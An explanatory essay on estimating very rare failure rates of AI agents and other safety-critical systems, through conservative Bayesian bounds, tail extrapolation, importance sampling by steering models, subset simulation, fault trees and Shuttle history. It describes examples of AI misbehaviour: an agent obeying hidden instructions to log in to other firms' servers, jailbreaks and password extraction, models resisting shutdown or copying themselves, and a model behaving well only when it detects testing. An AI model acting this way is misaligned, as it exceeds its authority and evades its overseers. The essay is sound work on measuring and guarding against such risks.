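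In the paper's main example, an expert is 99% confident that a safety system fails on fewer than 5 in 10,000 demands, and states nothing else. Before any test, the most pessimistic prior consistent with this statement assigns 99% probability to a failure rate of 5 in 10,000 and 1% to certain failure. The probability that the next demand fails is then about 1.05%, more than 20 times the expert's bound. After 50 demands without a failure, certain failure is ruled out, and the most pessimistic prior instead assigns the 1% to a failure rate of about 1 in 50. The probability that the next demand fails drops to 5.7 in 10,000. A short test removes most of the pessimism because it rules out systems that fail very often.

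The agent's figure of 50% comes from the same procedure. The assessor has stated only one belief, 50% confidence that the agent is fault-free, and the method calculates the lowest chance of success consistent with that belief and the test record. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the general form of this problem, for any number of past failures and any number of such beliefs. Each collection contains one Bayesian calculation for each compatible prior. The paper shows that as the number of future demands grows, the worst-case chance of no failure falls to the smallest posterior probability that the software is fault-free. This limit is 50% for the agent, which will face far more tasks than it was tested on.

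Salako and Muhammad also measured how much a standard result depends on the details of the prior. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands are enough for a 99% chance that the next 46 will be clean too. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. With only these probabilities, the same claim requires 46,861 clean demands. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads its probability within each range.

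The worst prior depends on which quantity is being estimated. For the agent with a 50% chance of being fault-free, the chance that the next task fails is highest if a faulty agent fails about 1.3 times in 10,000 tasks. An assessor who reused this prior for the ten million tasks would report a 78% chance of success, when the worst case is 50%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that reusing a prior this way always gives an optimistic answer. A cautious assessor therefore has to find the worst prior again for each quantity.

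### Results for driverless cars

Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the method to a question RAND had studied, which was how many miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that driverless cars are at least as safe as human drivers. They assumed that developers aim for a car a hundred times safer than a human driver, and that before any road test an assessor has some confidence that the developers have succeeded. This confidence might come from simulations, or from simple backup systems that can stop the car safely and that engineers can verify without understanding the machine learning.

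If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the car meets the developers' goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence. The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human death rate, so the odds in the car's favour start at nine to one and must reach nineteen to one. A car at the goal has a 99% chance of causing no death over 69 million miles, while a car just above the human rate has about a 47% chance, so driving that far without a death roughly doubles the odds.

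If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the same calculation requires 476 million miles. RAND's figure of 275 million lies between the two, so the conservative method can require more or less driving than the frequentist one, depending on how much confidence the assessor can justify beforehand. A uniform prior gives the same answer as RAND to within one mile, while a Jeffreys prior gives about 176 million.

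The conservative method requires much more driving once people have died. In one example, the cars have caused 43 deaths and the company wants to show that their death rate is still 20% below that of human drivers. Frequentist testing, the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior all require between 5 and 6.4 billion miles. The conservative method requires 79 billion, even though the assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars meet the developers' goal. The worst prior now puts that 90% at the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible, one death per million billion miles. Cars that safe would almost never cause 43 deaths, so under this prior the deaths count very heavily against the cars being safe.

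### When the record doesn't match real use

All these calculations assume that the test conditions match the conditions of use. Zhao, Salako and colleagues also considered a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and is about to move to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, all those miles count there too. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death in the new city. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than twice the distance it drove in the first city.

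More driving in the first city can't remove this doubt. In the worst case, the remaining 1% or 20% is the probability of a car that is almost perfect in the first city and slightly worse than a human driver in the second. Such a car would produce the record the assessor has seen. An extremely long clean record can even increase the miles required in the second city, because it makes this case more likely relative to the others. The company's agent has the same problem if its real tasks might be riskier than its tests, and only experience with real tasks would help.

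A record can also mislead by leaving out detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that watches a driverless car's planned movements and decides whether to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but some logs record that a failure occurred and not which kind. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor meets a very strict target. As long as there are no failures, the missing detail does not change the result.

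After a single failure, taking the type of failure into account can matter a great deal. Suppose the monitor has made 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An analysis that considers the type of failure requires about 10 trillion further correct decisions to restore the assessor's earlier confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an analysis that ignores it. The difference arises because a good monitor might hardly ever make this particular kind of mistake, in which case the failure is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. If the assessor can't set a minimum rate for each type of failure, no number of further successes is enough to restore that confidence.

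Salako and Muhammad show that even a worst-case method can be dangerously optimistic when applied to a poor log, because its guarantee holds only for the evidence and model used in the calculation. If the types are unknown, they recommend repeating the analysis for every possible combination of types and reporting the worst answer. The log for the company's agent should at least distinguish a login to another firm's server from, say, an unauthorised payment.

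They found a similar problem with the assumption that failures are independent. In one example, an assessor is slightly unsure of this assumption, and as clean decisions accumulate, the worst-case confidence in the monitor first rises but eventually falls towards zero. A very long clean run can come from a monitor that has repeatedly met the same easy conditions, and under the worst prior this explanation gains weight as the run grows.

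### Is the prior arbitrary?

Critics of Bayesian methods can use the agent's figures to argue that, with no failures to correct the prior, assessors could choose whichever prior supports the decision they prefer. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both meant to assume little, and their mean failure rates after the tests differ only by a factor of two. Yet the chance of ten million tasks without a failure is 0.1% under the uniform prior and 3.2% under the Jeffreys prior, a factor of thirty. Adding a 50% prior probability that the agent is fault-free can raise that chance to 99.99%.

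A Bayesian can answer that leaving out the prior doesn't supply the missing knowledge. A confidence bound doesn't give the probability that this agent will complete its tasks, and anyone who reads it that way is reasoning much as if they had a uniform prior. A stated prior can at least be examined, and in conservative inference critics need to examine only one or two beliefs, because the method doesn't rely on the rest of the distribution.

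But the result still depends heavily on those one or two beliefs. For driverless cars, lowering the initial confidence from 90% to 10% raised the required mileage from 69 million to 476 million miles. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing the initial confidence on what share of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved to be free of dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini had already shown that such a history builds confidence slowly. By the rule of succession, a development method that has produced eight safe systems out of eight has a 90% chance of producing another. To reach 99%, it would need 98 successes in a row, all in comparable projects. Few developers have a record like that, and they would also have to know that the earlier systems really were safe.

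The objection therefore holds against priors chosen for convenience and strong beliefs without a track record. It is weaker against a belief about a small part of the system, such as the program that blocks the agent's connections, because engineers can gather evidence about that part separately.

### Is the worst case too harsh?

Bishop and colleagues thought that their method could be too conservative. After a billion demands without a failure, most people would conclude that the failure rate is lower than they first stated. Under this method, an expert who states only that the rate is probably below 5 in 10,000 can never conclude that, because the worst prior places all the expert's confidence at the edge of the stated range, where no real expert would place it.

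In a more extreme case from Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper, an assessor states only a probability that the software is fault-free, and the software then fails once. The worst-case probability of future success is then zero, no matter how many demands the software has handled correctly. They attribute this result to how little the assessor has stated. The stated belief does not rule out software that fails almost every time and has so far been extraordinarily lucky. The assessor can rule it out by stating another belief, if there is evidence for one. As the stated beliefs become more detailed, the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

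This reply is convincing when the missing belief is easy to supply, as it is for software that has already handled thousands of demands. But the worst case still isn't always a useful guide. The figure of 79 billion miles that driverless cars would need after 43 deaths depends on allowing for an almost infinitely safe car, a possibility few people would take seriously. An assessor should check the prior behind a worst case before acting on it.

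That prior is plausible for the company's agent. It describes an agent that fails once in 1.3 million tasks, and 10,000 clean tests are almost no evidence against such a rate. A milder prior doesn't justify the release either. Suppose the assessor spreads the 50% probability of a faulty agent evenly over the orders of magnitude between a failure rate of one in ten million and certain failure. The chance of ten million clean tasks after the clean tests is then about 73%, which leaves more than one chance in four of an action that the company has decided must never happen.

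## Can rare failures be estimated from more frequent ones?

The calculations so far use only whether the agent passed or failed each test. The agent will usually pass a task whether it would fail once in 1,000 attempts or once in a billion. If testers can measure that difference, they can learn something even from a run with no failures. Waymo similarly uses injuries to learn about deaths.

Researchers have mainly tried two approaches for language models. One is to measure how close the model comes to failing on each test input and extrapolate to rarer inputs. The other is to alter the model so that it fails often, then use the results to estimate the original model's failure rate.

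### Extending a line to rarer inputs

Jones and colleagues measure a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query once. A few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities often account for much of the risk, so a developer wants to know the highest elicitation probability among all the queries that will arrive after release.

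Their forecast relies on extreme value theory, the mathematics of how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard curves. Jones and colleagues assume that it follows the Gumbel distribution, in which case the top of the sample lies close to a straight line on a suitable scale. The procedure has four steps:

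1. For each of *m* test queries, the testers measure the elicitation probability *p* and convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
2. They take the ten highest scores and note what share of queries scores at least that high, from about 1/*m* for the top score to about 10/*m* for the tenth.
3. They fit a straight line to these ten points: ln(share) = *a*ψ + *b*.
4. They extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries they expect in use, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

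On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose the company repeats each of its 10,000 test tasks many times and finds that one task in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and that one task in 10,000 has a failure probability of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase in queries again multiplies the exponent by two-thirds.

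| Share of tasks | Failure probability per attempt is at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | one in a million | measured |
| One in 10,000 | one in 10,000 | measured |
| One in 100,000 | one in 460 | extrapolated |
| One in a million | one in 60 | extrapolated |
| One in ten million | one in 15 | extrapolated |

Averaged over all tasks, these figures imply about 1.3 failures in ten million tasks, which means a nearly three in four chance of at least one. Yet the same agent would have a well over 99% chance of completing 10,000 test tasks without a failure. The repeated attempts give the forecast information that such a test would not, but the forecast also depends heavily on the line, because more than nine-tenths of the expected failures come from the riskiest one in 10,000 tasks, and a test set of 10,000 contains about one such task.

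Extreme value theory doesn't guarantee that the line is straight, because it allows two other curves and gives little guidance on how large a sample has to be. Jones and colleagues' intuition comes from language model training, where error falls smoothly as a power of the computing effort. Searching more queries for a high elicitation probability is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect it to progress similarly. The method's forecasting accuracy is a better argument for it than this intuition.

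To test it, they chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a language model write 100,000 queries on each. Repeating every query thousands of times would have taken too much computation, so in most experiments they measured the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, or a keyword from that sentence. They could calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to words. They then used a small set of queries to forecast the highest probability in a large set.

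When forecasts for 90,000 queries were made from 900 queries, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large, although mostly for probabilities that were already tiny.

Jones and colleagues compared this with a simpler forecast that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. The simpler forecast was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Ordinary queries dominate a fit to the whole sample but provide little information about the most dangerous ones.

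They also asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own data to another computer, using 100,000 sets of standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the test set had raised that probability above one half, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

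The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, the same ratio as for the company's agent. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they considered it too expensive to generate the millions to billions of queries needed to check this.

### If the test set misses a kind of failure

The line reflects only the kinds of input that produced the ten highest scores. Suppose one real task in 100,000 involves a document with a hidden instruction to log in to another firm's server, and the agent obeys half the time. There is about a 90% chance that 10,000 tests include no such task. In that case, the company would still forecast about 1.3 failures. But ten million real tasks would include about 100 of these documents, and the agent would fail about 50 times.

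Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out how much this and other problems contribute to the error. Chance variation in the ten highest scores makes the forecast too high on average. A curved tail can make it too high or too low. If the test set is missing a rare and dangerous kind of input, the forecast is lower, and this effect can outweigh the tendency to forecast too high.

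They then tried the method on real users' prompts that were labelled toxic in a dataset. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

This result is worse than the one Jones and colleagues reported, which may be partly because the queries came from a different source. In the earlier study, one model following one set of instructions wrote all the queries on each topic. Real users ask for many different things, so a small sample of their prompts is more likely to miss a whole category. The company's agent will also receive tasks from real users.

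Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the worst scores in the deployment from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. The small test sets usually contained none of the strongest attacks. Their method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while ordinary safety training reduced it less than sixfold. In a second experiment, in which an agent had to avoid traps on a grid, their method did no better than training the agent to perform well.

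A model can also become more predictable by becoming more likely to fail. In an early version of the password experiment, the forecast error fell to about a ninth of its original value, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this by blocking adjustments that would raise a risk score. They also checked longer replies, because the training had covered only the first word. In 8,064 replies, the original model leaked the password 388 times and the trained model never did.

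The method works only for kinds of task that the developers can sample during training. In the hidden-instructions example, the large training set would need to include such documents, and developers who had them could also test the agent on them directly.

### Making failures common and working back

Forecasting from a line requires an elicitation probability for every test query. For a well-trained model, most of these probabilities are too small to measure by repeated sampling, though often not zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

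To measure such probabilities with fewer samples, they used importance sampling, which means sampling from an altered system in which failures are common and then reweighting the results to estimate the probability in the original system. They altered the model by "steering" it. They compared its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and added the difference to its activity while it wrote, which made it more likely to produce harmful answers.

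The reweighting is possible because a language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer. For any answer that the steered model has written, the testers can therefore calculate how likely the original model was to write the same thing. The weight of an answer is

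weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all the failed answers, divided by the total number of answers.

Suppose the company steers its agent towards breaking rules and runs it 1,000 times on one task. The agent fails 200 times, in two ways. For simplicity, all failures of the same kind have the same weight.

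| What the steered agent did | Runs | Weight of each run | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed a password | 150 | one in 100,000 | 0.0015 |
| Used a password it found in a file | 50 | one in 10,000 | 0.005 |
| Did not fail | 800 | not needed | 0 |

The weights add up to 0.0065. Dividing by 1,000 runs gives a failure rate of 6.5 in a million for the original agent on this task. If the company tested only the original agent, it would need about 154,000 runs on average to see one failure. Most of the estimate comes from the kind of failure that was less common in the steered agent, because steering made it only 10,000 times more likely, compared with 100,000 times for guessing a password.

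The method works whether or not the failure rate follows a line or other curve, but the altered model must be able to produce every failure that the original can, and often enough for those failures to appear in the sample. Angell and colleagues meet the first condition by mixing some of the original model into the steered one. They also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, so that the two models don't diverge too much.

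Such drift is a serious problem for long tasks. If the original model gives each token in a run of 1,000 tokens just 1% less probability than the steered model does, the weight of the run is about 4 in 100,000. Small differences between runs then produce very large differences in weight, so a few runs can determine the whole estimate. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying. They explain how to extend the method to conversations, which would also require a realistic simulation of the user.

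In their tests, importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They checked the estimates against 10,000 direct samples per query, which is too few to confirm probabilities much below one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion, and nobody has checked those by direct sampling.

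The probability of failure also depends heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the tested model. One rephrasing of the request with the estimate of 5 in a trillion raised the probability to 1.5 in 1,000. So a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what will happen when the next user asks for the same thing. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among unseen requests, with good results. But the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the test set, and because they had split the rephrasings at random, both sets would usually have contained versions of the same request.

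Testers can apply importance sampling to inputs as well as to answers. Suppose nearly all of the agent's failures come from the 1% of tasks that involve passwords, and that it fails on one in 1,000 of these. Ordinary testing would find a failure about once in 100,000 tasks, a rate engineers call "five-nines" (99.999%) reliability. If the company draws half of its tests from password tasks, it will find a failure about once in 2,000 tests, and it can correct for the oversampling by giving each password test a weight of 1/50. However, it has to know which tasks are dangerous, and it will learn little about failures elsewhere.

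### Following a path between two models

Developers often have a version of a model saved before its last round of safety training, which fails more often than the later version. Logit-path extrapolation uses both versions to estimate the later one's failure rate. Testers combine the two versions' logits, the numbers from which a language model calculates the probabilities of the next token, in different proportions. This creates a series of models that range from the less safe version to the safer one. Testers measure the failure rates of several models in the series that fail often, fit a line to the logarithms of those rates, and extend the line to the safer version.

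In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) developed this into a method that needs only one such point. In their main example, they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. The model failed when it wrote an ordinary comparison instead. Two thousand samples usually contained no failure, and it took a few hundred thousand to measure the failure rates before and after training by direct counting.

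To amplify the failure, they reverse the effect of the safety training and then go further in the same direction. They describe each model on this path by a number α. The trained model is at α = −1 and the untrained model is at α = 0. Higher values exaggerate the difference between them:

ln *p*_α(token) = ln *p*₀(token) + α × [ln *p*₀(token) − ln *p*₋₁(token)] − a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

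Next, they choose how much amplification to use when measuring failures. With too little, there are hardly any failures to count, and with too much, the failure rate approaches 100% and the line bends. They find the range in between by measuring how far the amplified model's answers diverge from the untrained model's, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether an answer is a failure.

Finally, they estimate the failure rate from a single batch of 1,024 answers. The batch gives one point on the line, and its slope comes from the failed answers themselves. The failure rate *P* is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers. The slope of its logarithm therefore equals the average, over the failed answers, of how fast the logarithm of each answer's probability changes with α:

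slope of ln *P* = average slope of ln *p*_α(answer) among failed answers

Testers can calculate each of these slopes from the token probabilities they already have.

In the password example, one batch at α = 4.5 contained 124 failures, a rate of about 12%. The trained model is 5.5 units away. If the failure rate fell fivefold with each unit, the trained model would fail about 1.7 times in 100,000. If it fell sixfold, the model would fail about 0.6 times in 100,000. A fairly small error in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of nearly three.

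Reichherzer and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. Thirty-seven of the estimates were within a factor of three of the count, which is accurate enough to tell a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. Importance sampling with a carefully chosen altered model was more accurate on short pieces of code, but it required people or programs to judge about four times as many answers.

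The method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling in a straight line between the point of measurement and the original model. Reichherzer and colleagues call this an empirical property, as it is not mathematically guaranteed. They could test it only where failures could be counted directly, and every rate in the comparison was based on at least five observed failures. A developer would most want to use the method where no such counts are available.

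### If the altered model fails in other ways

Both methods use an altered model's failures to draw conclusions about the original model. Suppose the company's agent has a third way of failing on the task above. Once in 10,000 runs, it follows a link that automatically logs it in to another firm's server. Steering makes the agent more willing to break rules, but the agent doesn't recognise that following the link breaks one, so the steered agent fails this way equally often.

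The true failure rate is then about 107 in a million. There is a 90% chance that the 1,000 steered runs include no failure of this kind, in which case the company will estimate 6.5 in a million, about 16 times too low. If the failure appears once, its weight is 1, and the estimate will be about 1,000 in a million, more than nine times too high. Over many repetitions the estimates would average out to the correct rate, but almost every one would be badly wrong. Extrapolating along a path would also miss the third kind of failure in most batches, because the slope would come from the other two.

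Reichherzer and colleagues observed this problem in longer pieces of code, where a program can be insecure in several ways. They checked how many of the original model's failures had also appeared in the amplified batch. A selection of their results shows how much this mattered:

| Direct count, failures per 100,000 | Share of these failures also seen in the amplified batch | Extrapolated rate ÷ direct count | Reweighted rate ÷ direct count |
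|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 1.3 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 390 | 90% | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 19 | 97% | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Reweighting worked well when the amplified model reproduced nearly all of the original model's failures, but it was wrong by factors of 11 to 77 when the amplified model reproduced few or none. Extrapolation was more robust. It came close to the direct count in two cases where the amplified batch contained none of the original's failing programs, presumably because different insecure programs became rarer at similar rates along the path. In the third row, the estimate was about eight times too low, evidently because the rates differed.

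The objection is therefore strong, and testers can't easily check whether it applies. To know whether the altered model reproduces the original model's failures, they would need a sample of those failures, and they use these methods because they don't have one. Reichherzer and colleagues calculate both estimates from the same batch, and a large gap between them is a warning. If the two estimates agree, both may still have missed the same kind of failure, as they would for the agent that follows the link.

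### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Engineers who study the safety of structures have another way to estimate very small probabilities, called subset simulation. They split a rare event into a chain of more likely ones, each of which contains the next:

*P*(failure) = *P*(stage 1) × *P*(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × *P*(failure, given the last stage)

Engineers first draw a random sample and keep the tenth of cases that came closest to failure. They make small changes to these cases to generate a new sample, discard any change that moves a case back below the cutoff for that tenth, and again keep the tenth closest to failure. Because each stage keeps one case in ten, five stages reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000. For a failure rate that low, *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of about 100,000 samples, compared with ten million for direct sampling.

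This requires a score for how close each case came to failure. Engineers can use the load on a beam as the score for a bridge. For the company's agent, the score might be how far it got through the stages of searching for other computers, finding a password and entering it. The estimate would be too low if the agent could also fail without going through these stages, for example by following the link.

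Wang and colleagues had a computer learn the score from labelled examples of failures, so developers can't use this version for a failure that nobody has seen. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, they used the internal activity of a model that judges whether conversations are safe. Their estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. In these tests, at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker. Wang and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the estimate can rise above the true probability, but this doesn't rule out an estimate that is too low, which would be more dangerous.

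An outside tester often can't see a model's internal activity or token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a form of subset simulation that needs only prompts and replies. The method generates prompts from random numbers, using a second model's vocabulary, and changes the numbers slightly to get related prompts. Eshra and colleagues tested twelve models for excessively long replies, and ten of those for repetitive replies too, with as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. The resulting probabilities apply only to these artificial prompts and, as the researchers acknowledge, don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. They also changed considerably when a different model supplied the vocabulary.

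### From measurable failures to catastrophes

The failures in these studies include dangerous sentences, offensive words, leaked passwords, insecure code and replies that are too long. A person or program can recognise each in a single reply, and researchers can produce them thousands of times without hurting anyone. The company's agent must fail no more than about once in 200 million tasks, a rate thousands of times lower than the lowest rates that Reichherzer and colleagues checked by counting.

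More serious failures are also harder to amplify. The company could steer its agent towards breaking into servers, but only on an isolated network with imitation servers, where the agent might behave differently. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation, so they prefer extrapolation. To estimate the probability of losing control over AI, testers can amplify only behaviours that might contribute to it, such as resisting shutdown, and would still need to know how often these behaviours lead to disaster.

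The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour by examining a model's structure, without finding any input that causes the behaviour. In its example, a detector reports a catastrophe only if an action scores too high in 20 different respects at once. If researchers could find the feature inside the model that causes each high score, and if each feature were active one time in 100, they could multiply the probabilities to estimate a risk of one in 10⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

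To apply this to a whole model, the Center starts with a description of the likely inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together. It then approximates how each layer of the network transforms this description, and so estimates the probability that the detector reports a catastrophe. In principle, this calculation can cover inputs too rare to appear in any sample. One aim is to detect a model that behaves well in training because it classifies its inputs as a test, but would cause harm later. Such a model would occasionally misclassify a test as real use, so its probability of catastrophic behaviour should be higher than that of a harmless model, even if testers never catch it.

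The estimate relies on the assumption that the features activate independently, which lets the researchers multiply their probabilities. If one unusual input could activate all 20 features at once, the probability might be as high as one in 100 instead of one in 10⁴⁰. The method also needs a detector that recognises nearly every catastrophe, and the Center says it doesn't yet know how to build one. In the experiments it reports, its methods had not done better than importance sampling.

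## Can the probability be built up from the parts of the system?

Engineers have long multiplied the probabilities of separate failures, as the Alignment Research Center hopes to do with the features inside a model. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, computes the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the events that lead to it, such as valve failures, pump failures and human errors. Boyer (2018), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, traces it to engineers at Boeing and Bell Labs, who analysed the launch systems for nuclear weapons around 1960. The method suits rare accidents because it can estimate the probability of an accident that nobody has observed. Testers can easily measure three failures that each happen once in 1,000 demands, and if the three are independent, they coincide only once in a billion demands.

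### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. Suppose the company puts two safeguards around its agent. A monitor, a second program, reads each action before the agent carries it out and stops any that looks unauthorised. A filter then blocks connections to any address not on an approved list. The tree starts when the agent tries to log in to another firm's server.

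The agent never tried this in its 10,000 tests, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of attempts is 3 in 10,000 tasks. The company also stages attempts to test the safeguards, and finds that the monitor misses one in 100 of them and the filter lets through one in 1,000.

| What happens | Outcome | Probability per task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes no attempt | no harm | 99.97% |
| It tries, and the monitor stops it | no harm | about 3 in 10,000 |
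| It tries, the monitor misses it, and the filter blocks it | no harm | about 3 in a million |
| It tries, and both safeguards fail | unauthorised login | 3 in a billion |

The last row is the product of the three numbers. At that rate, the agent has a 97% chance of completing ten million tasks without an unauthorised login. The clean tests alone could not rule out 3,000 unauthorised logins over the same ten million tasks.

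A fault tree works in the other direction, from a failure back to its causes. Where any one of several causes is enough, an "or" gate joins them, and for rare causes the probabilities roughly add up. Where several things must go wrong together, an "and" gate joins them, and the probabilities multiply if the causes are independent. The company's filter might fail in two ways. The agent could go through a website on the approved list that forwards requests to other sites, which happens in 9 of 10,000 attempts. Or the filter program could have crashed (one in 100) and the switch that should then cut the connection could fail too (one in 100):

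9/10,000 + (1/100 × 1/100) = 1/1,000

Boyer advises analysts to keep dividing failures into smaller ones until they reach parts for which they have data. Fault trees then supply the probabilities at the branches of the event tree. The result is a ranked list of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident.

### One cause behind several failures

The figure of 3 in a billion assumes that the monitor and the filter fail independently. But if the monitor uses the same approved list as the filter to decide which actions look suspicious, both safeguards fail whenever the agent uses a forwarding site.

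Testing each safeguard separately would give the same results as before, with the monitor missing one attempt in 100 and the filter one in 1,000. But both safeguards now fail together in about 90 of 100,000 attempts instead of one. The rate of unauthorised logins rises 90-fold, to about 2.7 per ten million tasks, and the chance of completing ten million tasks without one falls from 97% to about 7%.

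Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Boyer gives an example with two valves that each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they are independent, both fail once in a million demands. The example then assumes that 4.7% of a valve's failures have a cause that disables the other valve too. With *p* for the failure probability of one valve and β for that share, the probability of losing both is approximately

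*p*² + β*p* = 0.000001 + 0.000047 = 0.000048

or 48 times the first answer. With a third valve, the independent calculation gives one in a billion, while the shared cause keeps the result at 47 in a million, which is 47,000 times higher. A more detailed model of shared causes lowers this to 26 in a million. The third valve therefore does little for safety, although on paper it makes the system a thousand times safer.

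The company could look for shared causes by testing both safeguards on the same staged attempts. About 3,300 attempts would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem with the list, provided that they used forwarding sites as often as the real agent does. To support a 95% chance of ten million clean tasks, the company would need about 175,000 staged attempts in which the two safeguards never failed together. Without dividing up the problem, it would need 580 million clean tasks. The claim would be somewhat weaker, since it combines two 95% bounds and either could be wrong. The staged attempts would also have to resemble the agent's real misbehaviour, which nobody has seen yet.

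### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two flights killed their crews. Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the 25th flight, when a seal failed in a booster rocket. Columbia broke up on its return in February 2003 because debris had damaged its heat shield during launch.

When shuttle flights began, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100, according to a February 2011 *Florida Today* article excerpted on collectSPACE, a space history site. NASA had experimented with fault trees for the Apollo programme in the 1960s. Boyer says people thought the estimated risk was too high, so the agency abandoned the method until after Challenger.

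Others continued to produce estimates. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) collects several of them. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a NASA director gives another, from a study made just after Challenger. For each estimate, the last column below shows how likely two or more losses in 135 flights would have been if it had applied to every flight.

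| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of at least two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, early 1980s | 1 in 100,000 | one in a million |
| Engineers, early 1980s | about 1 in 100 | 39% |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982, from engineering judgement | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% to 0.8% |
| Weatherwax, 1983, with more use of failure data | about 1 in 35 | 90% |
| Science Applications International, after Challenger | 1 in 78 | 52% |
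| First in-house assessment, limited in scope, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 28% |
| Unpublished assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 11% |
| Full assessments, 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 90 to 1 in 61 | 44% to 65% |

The two losses almost rule out the managers' number and are strong evidence against the 1982 estimate. They barely help to choose among the other estimates, because two losses in 135 flights are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any constant rate between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 19. The comparison is also rough because NASA kept changing the Shuttle, and the later assessments were of a safer vehicle than the one that first flew.

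NASA later estimated how dangerous the early Shuttle flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the latest risk model, which included what engineers had learned from 30 years of flights, to calculate the risk at earlier milestones. Boyer compares this to peeling an onion, because the analysts started at the end of the programme and undid the design changes one by one.

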